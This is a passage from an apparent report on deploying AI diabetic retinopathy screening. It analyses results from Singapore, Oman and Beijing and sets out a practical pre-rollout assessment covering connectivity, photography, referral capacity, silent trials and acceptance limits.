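Leaving graders out altogether would save still more reading but cost more overall, because more people would be sent to eye clinics unnecessarily. For every 1,000 people screened, the software alone would refer 171 who don't have referable DR to an ophthalmologist. At 120,000 screenings a year, that is about 20,500 unnecessary visits, compared with roughly 500 if graders check the flagged cases first. Singapore's semi-automated model is therefore mainly a way to keep eye clinic appointments free for patients who need them.

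The study's saving of $15 per patient comes to $585,000 for the 39,006 people, although Xie and colleagues give $489,000, or roughly 20% of the annual screening cost. They expect savings of $15 million a year by 2050, when Singapore may have a million people with diabetes. These figures depend on local prices. *Artificial intelligence for telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening* reports that the software's specificity, graders' pay and computing costs affected the result most. A New Zealand district that screens 10,000 people a year would save $150,000 at Singapore's rate, but a contract like the pilot's, with its reviews and upgrades, could easily use up those savings for several years.

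The model also leaves out the possibility that graders overrule correct flags, a mistake that reduced the number of cases found in the Thai calculation. If graders wrongly cleared one flagged case in ten, screening would find 49 of the 60 people with referable DR instead of 54, and the programme would wrongly clear more than 600 extra people a year. Singapore could measure how often graders make this mistake before it switches, because people still review every report and the programme can compare their decisions with the software's.

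### What the Singapore saving depends on

In the four polyclinics, 620 of the 9,407 people (6.6%) had ungradable photographs, far below the 28% of examinations without a result in Massachusetts. Part of the difference may arise because Singapore's graders assume that an ungradable eye is in the same condition as the other eye if that one is gradable. This spares the patient a trip, but DR can be worse in one eye, so the graders will sometimes miss disease. India's programme refers patients with one ungradable eye.

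In the semi-automated model, unclear photographs go to graders, which reduces the grading time saved. If 28% of patients had unclear photographs and the software flagged 23% of the remaining patients, graders would read the photographs of about 446 people in every 1,000, almost twice as many as in Singapore. A national service would therefore do well to improve its screening rooms first.

More people at the four polyclinics went to hospital for other eye conditions, such as glaucoma, than had referable DR (797 against 587). The table above does not include these other conditions. The version of SELENA+ used in Singapore also looks for glaucoma and macular degeneration. The software would have to find these conditions reliably before the programme could safely let it issue reports on its own.

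Screening less often would also reduce the number of photographs graders have to read, without any software. Aravindhan and colleagues are following people with no DR or only mild DR to see who could safely wait two or three years between photographs. Of the first 1,909 people with one-year results, 99.7% had not developed referable disease. If most of these people came every second year, as New Zealanders do, graders would have nearly half as many photographs to read. The researchers are right to wait for their second- and third-year data before drawing conclusions about longer intervals. Less frequent screening would also give graders fewer chances to spot glaucoma.

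According to Xinhua's *Singapore launches national AI medical model initiative using local clinical data* (2026), Singapore is already developing its next generation of tools. Its national SIMFONI initiative is training AI models on local data to help doctors care for patients with diabetes or eye disease. Connecting the models to the national electronic medical record is a later step, even though Singapore has been linking its health systems for years.

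### Oman's waiting times

Oman's health ministry has gone further than Singapore in publishing results. *Oman turns to AI to tackle diabetes-related blindness* (Subash, 2026) reports the ministry's August 2026 figures for its national AI screening project. The project had screened more than 43,000 people at 25 health institutions and referred about 30% of them, more than 12,000, to a specialist. The ministry also reports that waiting lists at specialist eye clinics fell by 87%. Lianhe Zaobao reports that clinics in Oman use SELENA+, but neither newspaper names the software used in the national project.

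Anas Al Kimyani, who directs the ministry's virtual health centre, said that the wait for an examination or treatment appointment fell from 62 days to eight during the first seven months. The 87% fall is therefore in waiting time, not in the number of people waiting.

The programme sends 12,000 people to eye clinics but could still shorten the queue, probably because people used to go to those clinics for the screening itself. Subash reports that a screening once took about an hour and a half, with eye drops, and now takes about 15 minutes. If all 43,000 people screened would otherwise have gone to a specialist, the project saved the clinics about 31,000 visits. If fewer than about 28% would have gone, for instance because most had never been screened before, it added to the clinics' load.

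The fall in the wait from 62 days to eight is believable. A clinic that sees 50 people every day of the week would have a queue of 3,100 at the start and 400 at the end. Shrinking the queue that much over seven months, or about 210 days, would take about 13 fewer new patients a day, a drop of about a quarter. But seeing 13 more patients a day would shorten the queue just as fast. Extra clinic sessions, or removing old names from the list, could produce the same fall without any AI.

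To check the claim, an outsider would need to know which clinics and months the ministry used to calculate the 62 days, and whether the figure covers all eye patients or only those with diabetes. The number of doctors and sessions before and after would show how much extra capacity contributed. Waiting times over the same months at eye clinics in areas without the project would help most, because they would show what happened without AI. The ministry could compare Seeb, Bausher, Suhar and Ibri, where the project has been busiest, with areas that have hardly used it.

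The ministry would also have to report how many referred patients turned up and how many of them had referable DR. Times of Oman's *National AI project screens over 43,000 diabetic patients to prevent vision loss* (2026) calls the 12,000 people "high-risk cases", but so far only the software has flagged them. The ministry also reports a sensitivity of 85% and an accuracy, meaning the share of all results that were right, of 91.3%. Together with the number of referrals, these figures imply that about 11,800 of the 43,000 people had the disease. The software would have found about 10,000 of them and missed nearly 1,800, and about 2,000 of the referrals would have been mistaken.

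The figures are consistent with each other, but they imply that 27% of the people screened had the disease, more than four times the share in Singapore's polyclinics. One possible reason is that a first round of screening finds a backlog of undiagnosed cases. Another is that the software could not read the photographs of many of the 12,000, as in Germany, which seems quite likely if the shorter visits no longer include eye drops. The ministry could settle the question by publishing the share of ungradable images.

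The reported 43.2% cut in operating costs has the same weakness. It needs a baseline, and the calculation should include the cost of cameras, licences and the clinic time spent on people who turn out to be healthy.

Oman plans to add health centres, particularly in remote areas, and eventually to screen every adult registered with diabetes. About 15% of its adults have the disease, so the 43,000 people screened so far are probably a small part of the total. Keeping the wait to eight days will be harder as more people are screened.

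### An eye clinic in Beijing

Reading photographs is a small part of an eye service's work, and a Beijing hospital has tried AI in much of the rest. *China Just Let AI Run an Eye Clinic. Here's What Happened* (Nield, 2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study of the project, AI-TEC. The title overstates the AI's role, because doctors kept oversight throughout. *Chinese Clinic Uses AI on Real Ophthalmology Patients* (Parker, 2026) reports that the clinic has used AI since November 2025, with five kinds of software agent. One kind takes the patient's history before the visit, and the others help with triage, diagnosis, treatment decisions and follow-up.

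The software was poor at reading images at first. The team had trained it on almost 27,000 hospital photographs, many of which were low quality and incompletely labelled. Ophthalmologists then supplied 1,426 sharp, carefully labelled photographs, which improved the software more than the whole earlier collection had. Its AUROC rose above 0.93. AUROC is the chance that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen eye with the disease than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

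Although the AI's readings were good, staff use started high and then dropped. In one month, about five months in, staff used the AI in only 41 of 1,113 examinations (4%). The researchers then reduced the clicks and typing required, and the next month staff used it in 259 of 1,126 (23%). One month's rise is weak evidence, since staff may have been responding to the attention. But the obstacle was the same as in New Zealand, where busy staff stopped entering information that another system already held.

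Even in the better month, 77% of examinations at the Beijing clinic did not use AI, although its designers had built the clinic around it. The figures measure use, so they don't show whether patients waited less or saw better. *Artificial Intelligence in Eye Disease*, an October 2026 review of 270 studies, finds that few of them measured effects on clinics' work or patients' treatment.

For DR screening, the most promising uses of AI beyond reading images are probably the administrative tasks between the photograph and the eye clinic. Software could book the appointment before the patient leaves, remind them the day before, call again if they don't come, and enter the next screening date, which New Zealand's staff typed by hand. It could do this at any hour and in the patient's own language. Unlike software that only reads photographs on a laptop, it would need access to the appointment system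 and the patient's record. Its calls would still run into wrong numbers and switched-off phones, as the researchers' calls did in Punjab.

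## How to assess a clinic before rollout

A developer can find most problems like New Zealand's paper grading forms in about two months, before any patient depends on the software. Regulatory approval doesn't replace this work. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers found an evaluation of clinical effectiveness for only three of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Even a thorough evaluation elsewhere doesn't cover local conditions such as the lighting in a particular clinic.

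The durations below are suggestions for a clinic that screens about 20 people a day. Some of the steps can overlap.

| Step | What to record | How long | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the clinic | Arrivals, waits, each person's tasks, what happens to a referral | One week, including the busiest day | Two observers, clinic staff, some patients |
| Measure the connection | Upload times, internet outages, power cuts | Two weeks | A technician |
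| Test the room and camera | Light, attempts, time per patient, reasons for failure | 100 patients | The staff who will do the job |
| Count eye clinic places | Free appointments, waiting times, past attendance | Two days | Head of the eye clinic, booking clerk |
| Run the software silently | The software's results and the graders' | 400 patients, about four weeks | Graders, a separate record keeper |
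| Set limits, then decide | Agreed limits, then the results | Two meetings | The clinic, the eye clinic, the developer, whoever pays |

### Watch an ordinary screening day

Observers should visit the clinic before it introduces the software. *Planning an artificial intelligence diabetic retinopathy screening program* describes how researchers did this at a family medicine clinic in Chicago. They used human-centred design, which means developing a service by watching and interviewing the people who will work with it. Observers can organise their notes under five headings: activities, environments, interactions, objects and users.

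The Chicago interviews showed that people wanted different things from the same project. The eye department wanted more patients to complete an eye examination. The family clinic's managers could also gain better quality scores and more revenue, but these mattered little to the medical assistants, who would do most of the work. The assistants already showed patients to their rooms, answered messages and restocked supplies, so they needed a programme that added as little work as possible. A developer who spoke only to the managers would probably have designed something the assistants had no time for.

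Observers can note when each patient arrives, how long they wait and, every ten minutes, what each member of staff is doing. The best time for the photograph is during a gap in the patient's visit. Ciku Mathenge, who led the Rwandan trial of same-day results, says in Cybersight's recorded panel discussion *Technology-Enabled Eye Screening Programs* that nurses in her programme photograph patients while they queue for the diabetes doctor. She says some clinics wait until after the appointment and lose patients, who by then have many other instructions to follow.

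Mathenge also found that some clinic heads were so protective of the new camera that they restricted who could use it. An observer should therefore ask who will hold the key to the room and who will take the photographs when the trained nurse is on leave.

The observers should also follow a few patients' records to the eye clinic and back. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of 18 studies, includes one in which paper records kept staff from tracking referrals. The review groups obstacles under the health system, staff, patients and technology, which makes it a useful checklist. It can't show which obstacles matter most, because the reviewers counted how often studies mentioned each one and did not assess the studies' quality.

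Bastos de Carvalho, Ware and colleagues (2026), in *Dissemination and implementation science for global ophthalmology*, argue that American programmes that photograph eyes in primary care often lose their early gains because too little attention goes to whether the organisation is ready, whether screening fits the daily routine, who pays, and whether staff support it. A developer needs to turn these broad headings into questions with factual answers. Clinics will usually say yes if asked whether staff are supportive, so a developer can learn more by asking which task the nurse will stop doing to make time for screening and who will pay for the licence in the second year.

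### Measure the connection at the busiest hour

Internet providers usually advertise download speed, but a cloud-based tool depends on upload speed. The technician should send a typical set of photographs to the company's server every 15 minutes during clinic hours, and record how long each upload takes and whether it fails. A general speed-test website may use a much closer server and overstate the speed.

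Four 3-megabyte photographs per patient total 96 megabits, which take 96 seconds to upload at 1 megabit per second and 6.4 minutes at 0.25 megabits per second. Uploading the photographs of 60 patients takes 96 minutes at the faster speed and 6.4 hours at the slower one.

The wait depends on how quickly patients come through. If the clinic sees all 60 in a four-hour morning, staff finish photographing one patient every four minutes. At 1 megabit per second, each upload finishes before the next patient's photos are ready. At 0.25 megabits, each upload takes 2.4 minutes longer than the gap between patients, so a queue builds and the last patient waits about two and a half hours for a result.

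The same arithmetic gives the clinic's lowest workable speed. Fifteen patients an hour produce 1,440 megabits of photographs, which need a steady 0.4 megabits per second to upload. At that speed the line would be busy all morning, and a single retaken photograph would start a queue. Doubling the speed to 0.8 megabits per second leaves some spare capacity and uploads each patient's photographs in two minutes.

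Calculated upload times are a minimum. *Telepointer technology in telemedicine* cites an old test in which a single medical image took 10 to 65 seconds to reach four different computers over a 1.5-megabit connection. Connections have improved, but upload times still vary with conditions at the receiving end. The developer should therefore plan around the slowest tenth of recorded uploads rather than the average.

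The technician should log internet outages and power cuts separately, because offline software helps only with internet outages. A one-hour outage in the example would leave 15 patients without a result. A power cut would also stop the camera. Kwesi Nyan Amissah-Arthur, an ophthalmologist at the University of Ghana, told the Cybersight panel that cameras for clinics like his need a built-in backup battery and should tolerate an uneven electricity supply.

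### Photograph local patients

The people who will do the screening should photograph about 100 patients, using the clinic's intended camera and room. If 20 of the 100 end up without a usable photograph, the true rate is probably between 12% and 28%. That range is wide, but a test of this size can still distinguish a clinic that will fail to get a usable photograph of one patient in 20 from one that will fail with one in four.

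Everyone who is due for screening should take part in the assessment, including those who look hard to photograph. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, the Liberian study, reports that 11.7% of participants had no gradable eye, but this excludes 232 people whose eyes the researchers could not photograph, mostly because of dense cataract. With those people included, 391 of 1,589 adults (25%) had no usable photograph. Most participants did not have diabetes. The 80 who knew they had it were older, and 35% of them had no gradable eye even after the exclusions.

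*Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* reports much better results, with 99.8% of 1,996 photographs gradable without eye drops. All were taken with one table-top camera under constant lighting.

The team also has to define what counts as a failure before it starts counting. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, a Sri Lankan study, reported a 31.0% failure rate before drops, counting any patient with at least one eye that either grader could not read. For 12.0% of the same patients, neither grader could read either eye. For planning referrals, the most useful definition is a patient the programme would have to send elsewhere because the software gave no result.

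For each patient, staff should write down:

- the light level beside the patient's head, which a phone app can measure roughly
- the number of attempts, and whether they used drops
- the minutes from sitting down to the last photograph
- the patient's age, and the likely reason for any failure

The remedy for a failed screening depends on why it failed. In *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in a Tertiary Care Hospital*, Antaki, Hammana and colleagues (2024) tested a tool called CARA on 115 patients in Montreal, and 15 got no result. Eight of the failures came from small pupils, clouded eyes or an uncooperative patient. In the other seven, the software hit a processing error or could not reach a decision. Blinds and eye drops might have prevented some of the first eight failures, but the company would have had to address the other seven.

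Time per patient limits how many people a clinic can screen. In the barriers review, one study reported an average of seven minutes for the whole AI screening, and another reported 10 to 15 minutes for the photograph. A four-hour session fits 34 patients at seven minutes each, or 16 at 15 minutes. Staff will get faster, so the team should compare the first 50 patients with the last 50. If the failure rate is still falling at the end, the operators need more practice, and the results do not yet show how suitable the room is. Training took from one hour to two weeks in the studies reviewed.

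In a bright room, a dark cloth over the patient's head need not slow staff down much. *Predicting CT-Based Coronary Artery Disease Using Vascular Biomarkers Derived from Fundus Photographs*, a Hong Kong study, used one with the lights on, and a screening took three to five minutes. The clinic can use a cloth on alternate days during the test and compare the failure rates with and without it.

### Compare referrals with appointments

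The eye clinic's booking clerk can tell the developer how many new patients the clinic can see each week and how long they currently wait. The developer then needs an estimate of how many people the screening program will refer to the clinic.

The figures in this example are illustrative, and a clinic should replace them with its own. A programme screens 1,000 people a year, 10% of whom have referable DR. The software can't read the photographs of 100 people, and the programme refers them all. For the other 900, the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 75%, so it flags 81 of the 90 people with referable DR and about 203 of the 810 without it. Including the 100 people with unreadable photographs, the programme makes about 384 referrals a year.

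The team could try to reduce this number by taking better photographs or by getting fewer false alarms. The table compares these options for an eye clinic with six free places a week, or 300 a year.

| Out of 1,000 people screened | Starting point | Ungradable falls from 10% to 4% | Specificity rises from 75% to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referable DR, flagged | 81 | 86 | 81 |
| No referable DR, flagged by mistake | 203 | 216 | 122 |
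| Ungradable, referred | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Total referrals | 384 | 342 | 303 |
| Referrals beyond the 300 places | 84 | 42 | 3 |

Cutting ungradable photographs by more than half removes only 42 referrals, because the software then flags some of the newly readable patients, most of them by mistake. Raising specificity by ten percentage points removes 81. Even perfect photographs would leave 315 referrals. Specificity matters more here because false alarms make up more than half of all referrals. If specificity were 95%, ungradable patients would outnumber false alarms, and it would make sense to improve the screening room first.

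Unless the eye clinic adds sessions, 84 surplus referrals a year would add 14 weeks to its waiting list by the end of the first year.

Antaki and colleagues estimated that, for 5,000 patients a year, false alarms would cost their hospital 118,100 Canadian dollars and inconclusive results 76,765. They expected the software to save $245,635 overall. But their calculation seems to leave out the cost of examining patients whom the software flags correctly. At the same price per visit, those examinations would cost about $144,000 and reduce the saving to roughly $102,000. A developer who uses a published savings estimate should check for omissions like this.

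A clinic may already refer many patients without screening them. The Chicago family clinic saw nearly 1,500 patients with diabetes in a year, and 822 were overdue for an eye check. It referred 323 patients to the eye department and expected about 130 to complete the visit. At the rates in the example, screening all 822 would produce about 315 referrals, almost the same number, but the eye department would see more people who needed its care.

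Low attendance can hide a shortage of appointments, as it has in Tanzania. In Liberia, 218 of 739 referred participants (29.5%) completed an eye examination. If 40% of the 384 people in the example attended, as in the Chicago estimate, they would use 154 of the 300 places, even though there are too few places for all 384.

### Run the software without acting on its results

In a silent trial, also called a "shadow trial" or "shadow mode", the software reads the photographs of real patients as they come through the clinic, but neither the patients nor their clinicians see its results, so everyone gets the usual care. The researchers later compare the software's results with the graders'. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial intelligence in context* that the lack of local evidence on how AI tools perform is a major gap in medical AI.

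Silent trials can catch faults that a test on stored images misses. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes software built at a Toronto children's hospital to predict from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on stored images but fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, in a silent trial from August to December 2020, and it flagged every kidney. The team first suspected differences in the children's ages and in which kidney was affected, but adjusting for these barely helped. Much of the drop came from the file format, because the software had learned from JPEG files and the new images were PNG files. Converting them to JPEG raised the AUROC to 0.85.

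AI screening could give unreliable results if a clinic's camera saves or compresses photographs differently from the cameras used to develop the software. Sending a dozen photographs through the whole system on the first day would show whether the results are sensible.

If the software shows staff nothing during the trial, they won't see prompts to retake poor photographs, and the trial will record more failures than the clinic would have in real use. The developer should let staff see messages about picture quality and hide only the disease results.

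The size of the trial depends on how many people with referable DR it includes. The Liberian researchers used a standard formula:

n = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) / L²

Here n is the number of people with the disease, S is the expected sensitivity and L is the margin of error. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, n is 139. The researchers expected 10% of participants to have DR, so they planned for 1,390 people. But they recruited general outpatients, few of whom had diabetes, and found only 11 cases. The software detected 10 of them, a sensitivity of 91% (95% confidence interval 59% to 100%).

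Measuring sensitivity to within ten points requires only 35 people with the disease. If 10% of patients have referable DR and 10% of photographs are ungradable, a trial of 400 people would include about 36 people with the disease and 324 without it whose photographs are readable. The 324 are enough to measure specificity to within five points. At 20 patients a day, the clinic in the example would need four weeks, or eight if only 5% of patients had referable DR.

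Published silent trials have often run longer. Antaki and colleagues recruited their 115 patients over five months. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month trial of software that predicts how long children will stay in hospital. The researchers summarised the results by month, which is useful because a single average can hide a gradual decline.

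At least two graders should read each set of photographs without knowing the software's result, with a third person to settle disagreements. The Liberian study did this, but its graders saw only the photographs given to the software, so neither the graders nor the software could detect disease that the photographs did not show. A later examination with drops found referable DR in one patient whose photograph was ungradable. Patients with ungradable photographs should therefore have their eyes examined during the trial. In Montreal, eight of the 15 patients without a result had referable disease, a higher share than among the rest, and they were 16 years older on average. The worked example assumes that disease is equally common in patients with and without a result, which is probably too optimistic.

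The record keeper should also test the software on deliberately bad photographs, such as a blurred one or one of a closed eyelid. Software that reports no disease from a photograph of a closed eyelid is unsafe, even if its sensitivity is high. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends this kind of stress test before clinicians act on a tool's results.

Silent trials need a safety rule. If the software flags a patient and nobody has read the photographs within a week, the record keeper should ask a grader to read them that day. The team should also apply early for ethical approval. The Liberian researchers began planning in April 2025, got approval in mid-June and enrolled their first patients in July. The Montreal hospital waived ethical review because its trial did not affect anyone's care.

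### Set the limits before seeing the results

The screening clinic, the eye clinic, the developer and the funder should agree on the minimum acceptable results before any of them sees the trial data, because people who have already spent two months on a project will find reasons to accept a disappointing figure.

Published standards are a starting point. Horton, Brady and colleagues (2020), in *Practice Guidelines for Ocular Telehealth-Diabetic Retinopathy, Third Edition*, ask American programmes for at least 80% sensitivity and at least 95% specificity, with every ungradable photograph counted as a positive result. Counting ungradable photographs this way raises the Montreal tool's sensitivity from 87.5% to 90% and lowers its specificity from 66% to 60%.

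Counting ungradable photographs as positive results makes the specificity target very strict. If 10% of healthy people at a clinic have ungradable photographs, specificity can't get above 90%, however good the software is. If 4% do, the software would have to clear 99% of the healthy people whose photographs it could read to meet the target.

A limit based on the number of appointments suits the clinic better. With 300 appointments and 10% of photographs ungradable, the software in the example needs a specificity of at least 85%. If the clinic cuts its ungradable rate to 4%, a specificity of 80% is enough. In the comparison of four products on Tanzanian photographs, specificity ranged from 70% to 79%, so all four would have needed a human check of the flagged photographs to stay within 300 appointments.

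A clinic can compare its screening room with the averages Horton and colleagues reported from 20 years of studies. Programmes that took two photographs of each eye could not grade 19% of patients without dilating drops and 4% with them. These figures are rough because the studies varied a lot, but a clinic that cannot grade 30% of its patients without drops has a problem to fix, while one at 15% is doing fairly well.

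The sensitivity limit should allow for the small number of cases. If the software detects 90% of the 36 people with referable DR, its true sensitivity could be as low as 80%. A team that can't accept 80% needs a longer trial or a better result.

### Go ahead, adapt or wait

If every measurement is within its limit, the clinic can start screening. If any are not, the team should look for a remedy and then repeat only those measurements.

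| What the team found | Remedy | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads take longer than photographing | Offline software | A suitable laptop or phone, and updates on every machine |
| The same, but offline software isn't available | A second internet connection, or overnight uploads | A monthly fee, or the loss of same-day results |
| Frequent power cuts | Backup battery | A one-off purchase and replacements |
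| Photographs fail in a bright room | Blinds or a dark cloth | Very little |
| Photographs still fail in the dark | Drops for the patients who need them | Up to 30 minutes each, and hours of blurred sight |
| Too many false alarms | A grader checks flagged photographs | Grader's pay, a later answer, some wrongly cleared patients |
| More real cases than the eye clinic can see | Extra clinic sessions, or referral only for more severe disease | Doctors' pay, or later treatment for milder cases |
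| Referred patients don't attend | Book the appointment before they leave, help with transport | Staff time and fares |

Having a person check the flagged photographs is often worth the time. In the worked example, a grader would spend about nine and a half hours a year checking the photographs of 284 flagged people, at two minutes each. An eye doctor would need 68 hours to examine the 203 false alarms among them, at 20 minutes each.

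Replacing the camera should come after the cheaper remedies. A table-top model can cost almost twice as much as a hand-held one, according to *Colocating Teleophthalmology Within Primary Care Settings to Improve Access to Diabetic Retinopathy*, an account of a pilot around Baltimore.

The clinic should delay rollout if nobody has time to take the photographs, or if the eye clinic can't promptly treat the patients screening finds with proliferative DR. Better software would not solve either problem. The developer can give the assessment to the health authority as evidence that a new post or a laser is needed, and return when it is in place.

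A clinic that goes ahead should begin with a few weeks of close supervision, because a silent trial can't show how patients react to a result or how long the conversation about it takes. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) covers this stage with DECIDE-AI, a checklist of 27 items that 151 experts from 18 countries helped to choose. The guideline treats the staff who use the software as study participants alongside the patients, so the team should record how experienced each nurse is and why a nurse disagreed with a result. The team can change the procedure partway through if it reports the change, as the researchers in Thailand did with their rule on ungradable images.

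DECIDE-AI has limits as a guide for developers. Vasey and colleagues wrote it to improve study reporting and warn that following it doesn't make a study good. They designed it for software that advises a clinician, while many eye-screening tools decide alone. The experts involved also dropped both items on costs because they considered costs a separate subject, so developers have to add their own. DECIDE-AI's opening items, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, are useful from the first week of observing the clinic. They cover current practice, the tool's intended users and its planned place in the patient's care.

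### Whether the assessment delays care

In a district with no eye screening, taking two months to measure clinic conditions delays care that could save people's sight. A rough calculation from WHO's figures for proliferative DR suggests that one person would lose their sight because of the delay for every 6,000 due for screening. This assumes that the risk builds up evenly and that all of them would have come for screening and received any treatment they needed.

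Delaying rollout for the assessment loses a twelfth of the benefit over two years. The assessment makes up for this loss if it helps the programme get about 9% more patients to treatment. That seems likely in many places, given how much the studies differ in their rates of ungradable photographs and attendance.

The team can also shorten the delay. If human graders are available, photography can start in the first month, because the silent trial runs alongside ordinary screening. If no graders are nearby, a silent trial would withhold the only reading a patient could get. In that case, it is better to use the software's results from the start and have a distant specialist check every photograph within days, much as in the Thai accuracy study.

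### Whether a pilot site is typical

The Baltimore pilot took place at three large practices that had many patients with diabetes and were enthusiastic about new technology. Each also named a doctor to champion the project. These are sensible criteria for choosing sites that will finish a pilot, but the results will probably be better than an average practice could achieve.

The same tool can perform very differently in two places. The Liberian paper compares its results with those of a study in Dominica that used the same make of camera and software. Sensitivity was 91% in Liberia and between 77.5% and 80.4% in Dominica. Specificity was 99.7% in Liberia and 91.5% in Dominica. Because Liberia had only 11 cases, chance could explain the gap in sensitivity, but not the gap in specificity.

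A developer who can afford three pilot sites should choose ones that differ, including one with the worst internet connection or the longest journey to an eye doctor in the area. The project's own staff should leave for the last two weeks of the pilot. If the failure rate jumps after they leave, the programme has to pay for the support they provided everywhere or simplify the work.

Later sites don't need the full procedure. Horton and colleagues advise that a programme with a proper validation study need not repeat it at each new site, provided it keeps its methods standard and checks quality continually. A change of camera or software may call for a new study. At each later site, the team can log the internet connection, photograph 30 patients and ask the eye clinic about available appointments within a week. If photographs were too poor to use for 10% of patients at the pilot sites, the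 same should be true of about three of the 30 at a new site. Eight or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100 checks, so if that happens, the team should inspect the room and watch the operator at work before the clinic opens.
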